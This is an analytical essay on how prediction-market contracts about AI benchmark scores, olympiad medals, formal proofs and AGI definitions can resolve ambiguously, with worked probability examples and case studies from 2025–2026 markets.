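In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model had solved 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that made the benchmark, got 11% in its own test. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes both figures and emphasizes elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get the best out of a model. OpenAI gave the model a Python tool, and Epoch AI used a different harness. A contract with a 25% threshold would have resolved "yes" on OpenAI's figure and "no" on Epoch AI's.

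Requiring a benchmark's makers to run the test removes the model developer's influence over the test conditions, but it adds a delay and lets the makers decide which models to test. ARC Prize, for example, chooses which models it tests. A capable model from a small company could miss a contract's deadline because nobody tested it.

"Publicly available" is ambiguous when a model is released in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went to a limited set of organizations on launch day and would reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A contract with a deadline that night would have needed to specify whether this limited access counted. The tested model may also differ from the one on sale. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build, according to TNW.

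A score reported for one model can include another model's answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported in June that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from more than 100 subjects. On 9% of the questions, Fable 5 fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8's correct answers don't count toward the score, it could be anywhere from 44% to 53%. A contract on whether Fable 5 would reach 50% should specify whether those answers count.

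### How much a score moves by chance

Suppose a model scores 68% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If each question is an independent draw with probability *p* of a correct answer, the standard error of the score is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] = √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000) = 0.0148,

or about 1.5 percentage points. Roughly two times in three, the measured score will be within 1.5 points of the true rate. A model with a true rate of 68% has about a 9% chance of scoring 70% or more in one run, and a contract with a 70% threshold would then pay YES on luck. If the developer can run the test five times and publish the best result, the chance rises to about 39%.

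These figures are based on the assumption that the model is equally unsure about every question. Real models get some questions right every time and others wrong every time. Suppose 600 answers are always right, 240 are always wrong and 160 each have a 50% chance of being right. The expected score is still 68%, but only the 160 vary between runs, so the standard error of a repeat run falls to 0.6 points. The chance of scoring 70% or higher would then be about one in a thousand. The standard error of 1.5 points still applies when predicting the model's score on another 1,000 questions of the same kind.

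A contract needs the smaller figure, since it settles on one particular set of questions. That figure is seldom available, because estimating it requires several runs. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a newer 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, once per model, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. ARC Prize also uses a single run. Rules can reduce the role of luck by requiring an average of, say, five runs, but somebody has to pay for them. Five runs of Astra at maximum effort with the Standard harness would have cost about $130,000.

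On a small benchmark, rounding a score can change how a contract resolves. The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, has 43 problems, two of them public, so each private problem is worth 2.4 points. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. One miss gives 97.6% on the 41 private problems or 97.7% on all 43, so if the figure came from a single run, it must have been rounded. A contract that requires "98% or more" would then resolve YES on the published figure and NO on the count of correct answers.

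### Dates and moving numbers

ARC Prize publishes results for an unreleased model up to 30 days after its public release, so a model that passes in December can reach the leaderboard too late for a December 31 deadline. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) handles this by specifying which column of the Center for AI Safety's dashboard to read and when, at about 5:00 pm Eastern Time on the 18th. Orrery's *Resolution Risk* describes a contract that instead uses the first accuracy figure shown on a named site for the next Claude Opus model.

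Settling a contract on the first published score is fast, but first scores are often wrong. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five numbers had changed after publication. The post gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. A contract with an 80% threshold would have settled as YES under the first and third scores and NO under the second, depending on when the resolver opened the page. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and 99.99% in the live post, while ARC Prize's best figure was 99.9%.

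Benchmark makers also change the scoring. ARC Prize changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 from the second-best player on each level to the median player on April 14, 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky human run could set too strict a standard, and gives the overall effect of the change as half a percentage point. The effect on a strong model can be much larger. If the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions and the median player in 13, a model that took 13 would score 59% on that level under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

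### Faulty questions and leaked answers

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which found that the reference answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible. The reviewers had selected questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate for the whole exam may well differ. But if 16% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that always gives the correct answer will score about 84%. A contract with a 90% threshold would then pay only if a model reproduced some of the mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the answer key.

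Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the revision corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems but none of the 7 that were removed, its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% without a new test. A contract that names only "FrontierMath Tier 4" doesn't specify which score counts.

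The revision of Humanity's Last Exam produced a separate test, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam as a "legacy" evaluation. If a model scored 62% on HLE-Diamond and 58% on the original, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had passed 60% on Humanity's Last Exam. The Good Judgment Open question describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions, which is a good reason to exclude HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000.

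Leaked answers can raise a score without any gain in ability. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3's public games by replaying human moves. The semi-private games are safer, but testing a company's model on them requires sending them to that company's computers. ARC Prize prohibits companies from retaining the games but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to a subset of its problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement. A contract can exclude the exposed subset from the start, even though access doesn't prove that a company trained on the problems.

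ARC Prize can remove a result if it finds that a company has manipulated the test. If a model's score of 86% appears on December 20 and ARC Prize withdraws it in February, a contract based on what the leaderboard "shows at any time" still resolves YES. A contract that requires a valid score has to specify how long the resolver will wait for a possible withdrawal. Good Judgment Open excluded disqualified entries from a question on the 2025 ARC Prize competition, and promised to move the question's closing date if the organizers postponed the competition's.

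### When the source moves or closes

Contracts on the same benchmark can use different sources for resolution. Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* describes a Kalshi contract that pays if any language model reaches 60%, as verified by a Center for AI Safety website. A Polymarket contract shown by Struct, on whether an OpenAI model would reach a stated score, relied on the leaderboard of Scale AI, a data company. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the exam together, but a model could still score 59.8% on one site and 60.1% on the other. Graders have to decide whether a free-form answer matches the reference answer, and Scale AI notes that different judge models and prompts can change the verdict in borderline cases.

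Polymarket's rules also contain a specific web address, but Scale Labs hosts a page for the exam at another address. If the old page stops listing new models while the new one continues, the resolver has to choose between the address in the rules and the "official leaderboard" that the rules mention.

A leaderboard that stays online but stops adding models is worse than one that closes, because it is harder to notice and a contract on what it shows will drift to NO while models keep improving. ARC Prize plans a new benchmark version roughly every year, so a contract with a 2030 deadline is likely to outlast interest in any current version. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* addresses this by using Scale AI's leaderboard only "if it remains up to date", and otherwise a consensus of reliable sources or of Manifold's moderators. This prevents a NO caused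 by an outdated leaderboard, but gives the resolver more discretion. The Halden contract avoids that discretion by using the last traded price, but it pays traders according to what they believed when the leaderboard closed.

### "Best AI model this month"

Contracts on the best model of the month depend on a model's rank rather than a fixed threshold, so the choice of ranking can decide the winner. In early September 2026, Astra had the highest scores on ARC-AGI-3. But TNW reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many tests, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

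A rule for ties can decide how a contract resolves. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 an index of 61 and Claude Fable 5 an index of 60, and called them "effectively tied". A contract on the best model could pay on Opus 5 or on neither, depending on whether the resolver followed the scores or the comment. The tie would not have affected a contract on the best company, because Anthropic made both models.

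Close results are common on rankings based on people's votes, such as the Chatbot Arena that Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms use. These rankings turn votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, a lead of 10 points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)) = 51.4%.

With 2,000 votes between two models, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.1 percentage points, so a 10-point rating lead is only slightly larger than the noise. Kalshi's rule that a tie doesn't count works if the site displays a tie, but many of the leads it displays are statistically meaningless. Exams can have the same weakness. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) analyzed the answers of 29 models and concluded that the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam might not separate the strongest models well.

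Default settings can also change the order. Suppose a leaderboard has a switch that adjusts votes for the length of the answers, and model A leads when it is off and model B when it is on. If the site changes the default on the 28th, a different model becomes "the top-ranked model" named in a contract. The rules should specify the setting of every switch, and the reasoning effort if the site lists the same model several times. At low effort with the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3, less than a third of its score at maximum effort.

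An index's publisher may also revise it after a contract opens and before its deadline. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of its index's tests, removed one and changed the weights. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) made smaller changes, mainly to grading, after which Opus 5 scored 63. A contract on whether any model would reach 62 by the end of August could therefore have resolved YES without a new model.

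### Perplexity as a yardstick

Some of these problems disappear if the measure is how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If it gives the actual tokens in a text of length *N* the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

A model that gives each token that appears in the text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. Scoring it doesn't require counting attempts or having a judge compare answers, and the sampling error is tiny when the text is long.

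On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but he thought perplexity was easy to game and a poor guide to much of what makes a model capable. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

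How a company would game the test depends on what is at stake. A company subject to a limit wants its model to look weak, and could improve the model in other ways without improving its prediction. A company that wanted to pass a milestone could instead train on text very similar to the test. Keeping the test text secret would make that harder, but outsiders then couldn't check the result.

Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give a text the same probability, with a natural logarithm of −2,000. One splits the text into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of e², or 7.4. The other splits it into 800 tokens and has a perplexity of e^2.5, or 12.2. Only the first would meet a contract's threshold of 10 or lower, although both predict the text equally well. The contract's rules can avoid this by requiring perplexity to be measured per character instead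 of per token.

### What a passed threshold is worth

Defenders of benchmark contracts argue that they settle about as cleanly as AI contracts can. Someone other than the developer can run the test, and ARC Prize even publishes replays of a model's games. If the rules fix all nine conditions, the resolver has little to do except read the score. Most of the hypothetical disputes described here come from omissions that a better drafter could have avoided.

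Critics object that a benchmark score may be a poor measure of useful ability. Astra's results partly support this. It nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 but scored the same as its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index, and TNW notes that it did worse on tests of banking support and scientific programming. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Kelly and colleagues found that models with very high scores on simple questions still fail some of them when asked repeatedly.

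The defenders are right about settlement, but only while the benchmark's makers maintain the test and keep its rules stable. The critics' objection is strongest when people treat a score as a sign of general ability, such as when a benchmark is part of a definition of AGI, and weaker when the ability in question is close to what the benchmark tests. For example, a contract on FrontierMath is decent evidence about whether AI can solve hard math problems with checkable answers, but weak evidence about whether it can run a business.

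How strict a contract's conditions should be depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 30% chance that by some date an AI can learn unfamiliar office software without help. If it can, she gives it a 50% chance of scoring above 85% with a minimal harness and a 95% chance with any harness. If it can't, she puts those chances at 10% and 60%.

| | Minimal harness | Any harness |
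|---|---|---|
| Chance that the contract pays YES | 22% | 71% |
| Chance of the ability after YES | 68% | 40% |
| Chance of the ability after NO | 19% | 5% |

With these invented numbers, a pass is more informative under the strict rules and a failure under the lenient ones. An exchange could list both contracts. The lenient one should never be cheaper, just as a later deadline on a ladder should never be cheaper than an earlier one. The difference in price would be traders' estimate of the probability that a model will pass only with a better harness.

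## Contracts on a first achievement: olympiad medals and mathematical proofs

A contract on a first achievement pays if an event happens once, such as an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. The IMO avoids some of the trouble with benchmarks because an outside body sets six new problems each summer, so no model can have trained on them before the contest. But after OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, contracts with almost identical titles resolved differently, some to Yes and others to No.

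### Two forecasts and a play-money market

In November 2021, while arguing about how AI would progress, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as something they could both forecast. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives the stakes as credibility, measured in bits. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or 1 bit, if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

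Yudkowsky and Christiano started from the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win gold. Yudkowsky noticed that its rules required the AI's developers to release it as open source before the first day of the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast as "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano also dropped the open-source rule, but still required that the AI exist before the contest. They were therefore forecasting slightly different events. An AI finished in October 2025 that solved the July problems could have counted for Yudkowsky but not for Christiano.

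Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* turned the forecasts into a play-money market. It resolves YES if either man acknowledges "that an AI has succeeded at this task". Because one acknowledgment is enough, the rule favors YES. If each man had an independent 3% chance of conceding by mistake, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.97², or about 6%.

Traders also had to guess what the two men would accept. Early in 2025, in the comments on Manifold, one trader argued that a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, as long as it had never seen them. Another replied that the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on. Christiano ended the argument by saying he would judge only on the 2025 contest. He later published a fuller set of conditions:

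- The AI's makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best.
- It had to run "within 4.5 hours for each day's problems", the limit for human contestants.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. People could translate the problems into the formal language, but only in a way that wouldn't help a human contestant.
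- In ordinary language, it had to submit one proof per problem, though it could choose that proof from many drafts.
- Only complete solutions counted.
- A company could grade its own answers if its conclusion looked "defensible".

DeepMind's 2024 entry earned 28 points, a silver-medal score, but needed two to three days of computation, so the time limit would have excluded it even if it had scored higher.

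These rules worked for a market in which traders trusted the two men, but were less suitable where cash prizes were at stake. Manifold seems to have voided a sweepstakes version of the market in December 2024, and a commenter on the site explained that its criteria were "not really good enough".

### Two gold-medal scores

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, July 19, 2025, and Google DeepMind announced its own on Monday, July 21. Each company's model solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum score for gold.

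IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they used for students, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). OpenAI had three former IMO medalists grade each proof and required them to agree, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. A contract that required official grading would have counted only DeepMind's score, but Christiano's rules allowed both.

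In official grading, the IMO's coordinators could confirm that the proofs were correct, but they had only each company's word that the time limit was kept and that no human helped. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power used and any human involvement.

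The mathematician Terence Tao listed ways in which a team leader could turn a weak group of students into gold medalists. The leader could give them several days, rewrite the questions, offer hints, submit only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraw if none was good. Tao said he would not comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) accepts his objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing models, because almost all students would still score zero with most of that help. That argument is reasonable for judging AI progress, but resolving a contract with a time limit requires the information Tao asked for, since a model that ran even slightly over the limit would fail.

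### Why the real-money contracts went to NO

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* offered YES at 30 cents in about April 2025. According to its summary, the contract would pay if an AI won the gold medal, but the full terms required an AI to win the IMO Grand Challenge or the grand prize of the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO). The trading firm XTX Markets created AIMO to encourage open development, and the $5 million grand prize is for the first publicly shared model to perform at gold level, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute. OpenAI and DeepMind had both used private models, so their scores could not settle the contract as YES under Kalshi's terms.

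Polymarket named the same two prizes as its resolution sources. Its rules, shown in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, opened with a promise to pay if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year. Anna, holding YES, could point out that Dolinar had confirmed that DeepMind's 35 points were "a gold medal score". Ben could reply that neither named source showed a winner, and that the IMO gives its medals to students. Ben's side prevailed, and the last trades priced NO at 99.9 cents, after about $1 million in trading. The open-source rule that Yudkowsky had dismissed four years earlier probably affected these traders' payouts more than the models' performance in July did.

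Before the contest, a commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noted that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If so, both prices could have been reasonable forecasts.

Polymarket listed the contract again for 2026 with the same sources. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows YES at 82 cents in June, before the contest. Traders may have expected either an open model to win the prize or the resolver to follow the first sentence of the rules this time.

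A contract's start date can matter as much as its resolution source. Struct's *Nothing ever happens AI edition* shows a Polymarket contract that bundled several AI milestones, including an IMO gold, but counted only events from September 19, 2025 onwards, two months after that year's contest had ended.

### Gold with a public model

Other markets depended on whether a model already available to the public would reach gold. Soon after the contest, Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported success with a set of prompts that made a public model check and refine its own proofs. An early version used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest.

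The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) nevertheless resolved it NO on July 29, because no public model had come close to gold in tests by MathArena, a site that evaluates models on math contests. A trader objected that Huang and Yang's result should count, or that others should at least have time to try clever prompts on older models. The creator replied that Huang and Yang's prompts had included hints, and that anyone who has read the solutions can steer a model towards them. He also promised YES bettors double their lost winnings if the same prompts and models reached gold or nearly gold in 2026.

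His decision seems to fit the purpose of the market's rules, but they didn't mention prompts. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* had the same gap, and a trader there asked how much scaffolding, another word for a harness, the rules allowed. Both markets required the model to exist before the contest but didn't require the same of its harness.

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* was more loosely worded and resolved YES without relying on any of these distinctions. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open because it required the AI to be open-source.

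| Contract or question | Deciding clause | What happened after the July results |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, gold on any IMO by the end of 2025 | Either forecaster's word | Rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement |
| Manifold, gold at IMO 2025 | Human time limits, report within a month | Both results appear to qualify for YES |
| Manifold, gold on this Olympiad | None beyond winning gold | Resolved YES |
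| Manifold, publicly accessible before the contest | Public access, no outside hints | Resolved NO |
| Manifold, published before the contest | Earlier publication of the model | Fell to 6% |
| Polymarket, gold in 2025 | Two prizes as sources | NO traded at 99.9 cents |
| Kalshi, gold before 2026 | Two prizes as sources | The July results don't qualify |
| Metaculus, open-source gold | Open source | Stayed open |

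A private bet shows how a short exception can prevent this confusion. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager with Michael Vassar that used Metaculus' conditions except the open-source one. The bettors also named the writer Zvi Mowshowitz to adjudicate any disagreement.

### How a proof checker settles a theorem

Olympiad proofs need human judges, who can miss a mistake or disagree about one. A proof checker does their work with a program. With Lean, a widely used one, the process has four steps:

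1. Somebody writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof in the same language.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms.
4. Lean accepts the proof only if every step passes. A further command lists the assumptions it used, which exposes any step that the writer left out or took for granted.

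Anyone can repeat the check of a formal proof on their own computer. The resolver doesn't need to understand the proof, and a company gains nothing by choosing friendly graders. A theorem also stays proved, unlike a benchmark score, which can change after publication. The resolver's error rate should be very close to zero on the narrow question of whether a formal statement has a proof.

AI contributed to the solution of two famous problems in November 2026. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about where a function linked to the prime numbers equals zero. The other was VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the theorem implies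 that, for ordinary numbers, no method can find the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

### What a contract on a proof must still fix

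Suppose an exchange listed the contract "Will AI prove VP ≠ VNP by the end of 2026?" Lean could confirm the proof, but the rules would still have to define what counts as VP ≠ VNP and what counts as AI.

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement it is given, which may not be the statement people have in mind. For example, Lean's usual conventions make 1 divided by 0 equal 0, and make 2 − 3 equal 0 when both are natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is false or trivially true. The choice of number system can also make a statement false. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement that the permanent is hard to compute in every number system would therefore be false, and a contract that required its proof could never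 resolve YES.

The best protection is to publish the formal statement before trading starts. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contains a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so a contract could name that definition and the Mathlib version. If Mathlib has no definition for a problem, a few mathematicians could check the formal statement in advance. This is much less work than checking a proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter.

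Attribution is harder, because Lean's check of a proof doesn't show who wrote it. In early December 2026, Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* described a number theory result by a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Computers checked the main theorems. If a contract required a proof "by AI", YES holders would say the agents did the work, and NO holders would ask how much of the approach came from Pagano.

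The rules could allow different amounts of human help. A strict version would let people supply only the problem and general instructions written beforehand. A looser one would let them suggest approaches as long as the AI wrote every step of the proof. The loosest would accept any proof in which AI had a substantial part, but traders would dispute what counts as "substantial". Enforcing the strict version would require complete logs of what people told the system, and a company could leave a conversation out. An exchange could avoid most of the problem by listing a contract on whether anyone, human or AI, proves the theorem by the deadline. It could list a second contract for traders who care about attribution, with wider spreads to match its risk.

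Contracts on who achieves a result first should specify which event counts and compare times, not just dates. Anthropic and OpenAI would have tied on VP ≠ VNP under rules that compared only dates, but Anthropic would have won under rules that compared times of public release. Suppose one company posts a proof in ordinary language at 10 am, a rival posts a complete Lean proof at 2 pm, and the first company adds its own Lean version at 6 pm. The first company wins if any correct proof counts, but the rival wins if the proof must be checked. The olympiad had a similar problem, because OpenAI announced its gold-medal score first but DeepMind had the first official grading. A company's private discovery date would be a poor criterion because outsiders can't verify it.

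The source can also impose a delay unrelated to the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, waits at least two years after publication before awarding its prize. A contract on whether the problem "is solved before 2027", with the Clay prize as its only source, would therefore resolve NO despite the November proof. The olympiad contracts had the same flaw, because they used a prize with extra conditions to represent the achievement.

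### What one success reveals

As far as the companies' disclosures show, the July scores met Christiano's conditions for gold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades Yudkowsky's forecast a hit, under a rule that requires an AI built before the contest to reach the gold cutoff under competition conditions. But Christiano had also given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 in most years. Neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025, which is consistent with that forecast.

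Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about new ability. The five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. A slightly different set of problems could have changed the medal for the same models.

Christiano anticipated this risk, estimating that an AI limited to certain standard types of problem would earn gold in 10% to 20% of years, when the contest happened to suit it. If such an AI entered four contests, its chance of at least one gold would be between 1 − 0.9⁴ and 1 − 0.8⁴, or 34% to 59%. The gold cutoff also varies from year to year because it depends on the students' scores. DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 would have earned gold in 2017, when the cutoff was 25.

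A contract on a named theorem doesn't depend on a medal cutoff or on how hard that year's problems are. But it shares the medal contract's bias of counting only successes. If an AI company tries 200 open problems and proves one, a contract on that problem resolves YES, and the company doesn't have to disclose the 199 failures. A contract on how many problems from a list chosen in advance have checked proofs by a given date would tell readers more about how good AI is at research mathematics.

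## Defining general or transformative AI so that it can be settled

A question can also use a preset list of abilities as a proxy for general intelligence, with a test for each ability and a requirement that one AI system pass them all. Metaculus has two widely quoted questions of this kind, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and a stricter one on the first general AI system. Neither had resolved by about mid-2026, when Metaculus showed a median forecast of September 3, 2027 for the weaker question and November 8, 2030 for the stricter one.

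### The weaker question, part by part

| Part | What the system has to do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The prize has lapsed, and five-minute tests are too short to settle it |
| Common sense | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Almost certainly within current models' ability |
| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | Ability met, but a condition on training data is hard to verify |
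| Game | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Nobody appears to have published a qualifying run |

In the Loebner contest, a judge held typed conversations with a program and a person at the same time and tried to tell which was which. The contest lapsed after 2019 without anyone winning the silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the prize itself, and Metaculus resolved it Ambiguous in March 2025. The question on weakly general AI can still be settled because it needs only a test of the same type, but Metaculus' administrators would have to decide how long such a test must last and how skilled its judges must be.

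*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four parts because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the system fail. A trader on the Manifold market *AGI When?* cited a study in which people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those conversations lasted five minutes, but the market requires at least two hours. Companies also usually train their leading models not to pose as people, so a model could be capable of passing for human and still fail the test.

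Winograd schemas test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the system has to say what is too big. This was difficult for computers when Metaculus opened the question, but it is hardly a serious obstacle now.

Every leading model would pass the SAT mathematics part of the question, which requires only about 600 points out of 800. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI* (2026) lists a near-perfect score for Astra on the hardest part of FrontierMath. However, the question also requires the system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that, and only its developer could check. Read strictly, the rule may therefore exclude every leading model.

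*Montezuma's Revenge* became a standard challenge because a player must do many things in the right order before earning any points. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it could learn this one too. But a model trained on walkthroughs of a famous 1984 game may not meet the question's requirement that it learn from "just visual inputs". Somebody would have to run the test, record the hours of play, and persuade the administrators that the earlier training on walkthroughs doesn't matter.

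### The stricter question, part by part

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, a play-money copy of the stricter question, lists four harder parts:

1. The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask questions designed to expose it.
2. Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
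3. It averages at least 90% on a question set covering many academic subjects, which AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020.
4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark also by Hendrycks and colleagues, with one answer per problem.

Current models very probably meet the third part and may well meet the fourth. But both tests are old, and neither is among the headline Astra results that AGI Society lists, which cover harder mathematics, computer use and professional work. Developers may stop reporting a benchmark once it becomes too easy, which can leave a contract without a published score even when nobody doubts that models would pass.

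There seems to be no public report of an AI building the Ferrari. For the Turing test, AGI Society's comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Metaculus has a separate question on a similar test, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). A system passes that test if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, the system would pass if half the judges picked one of those people as the most likely machine. In October 2025, forecasters' median date for this test alone was May 10, 2029.

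The knowledge requirement has two versions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the Metaculus text as of March 2026, lists only a 90% average, while Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% in every subject. A system that averaged 93% but scored 70% in one subject, perhaps because of errors in the answer key, would satisfy the Metaculus version but not Manifold's. Manifold's rules also include a promise to follow "the same criteria" as Metaculus, so both sides of a dispute could cite them.

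Manifold's copy of the question can resolve without anyone running all four tests. It also resolves if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet the criteria, or if a committee votes that it does. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses.

Greg Brockman's remarks at Astra's launch wouldn't qualify. He would have had to say that Astra could pass these four tests, and AGI Society points out that he named no definition or test.

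Both questions also require a single unified system, to exclude bundles of specialized programs. AGI Society describes how an internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which Astra then formalized and checked. Together, the two models showed an ability that neither had shown alone. Companies increasingly sell products that pass work between several models, so a resolver would have to decide how closely the models must be connected to count as one system.

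### How one missing test holds up a YES

Suppose forecasters give the four parts a 95%, 95%, 90% and 30% chance of being met by some deadline. The chance that a system meets them all can't exceed 30%, the chance for the hardest part. If the parts are independent, it is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 24%.

If the failures never coincide, the chance is only 10%. Even if the first three parts became certain, it would rise no higher than 30%. Years of progress in mathematics and programming could barely change such a forecast.

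The 30% also combines the chance that a system has the ability with the chance that somebody demonstrates it. If there is an 80% chance that some system could pass all four parts by the end of 2029, but only a 25% chance that anybody would arrange the long Turing test and the Ferrari assembly for the same system, the chance of a full demonstration is 20%. A reader who took this as the chance of the ability would underestimate it by a factor of four.

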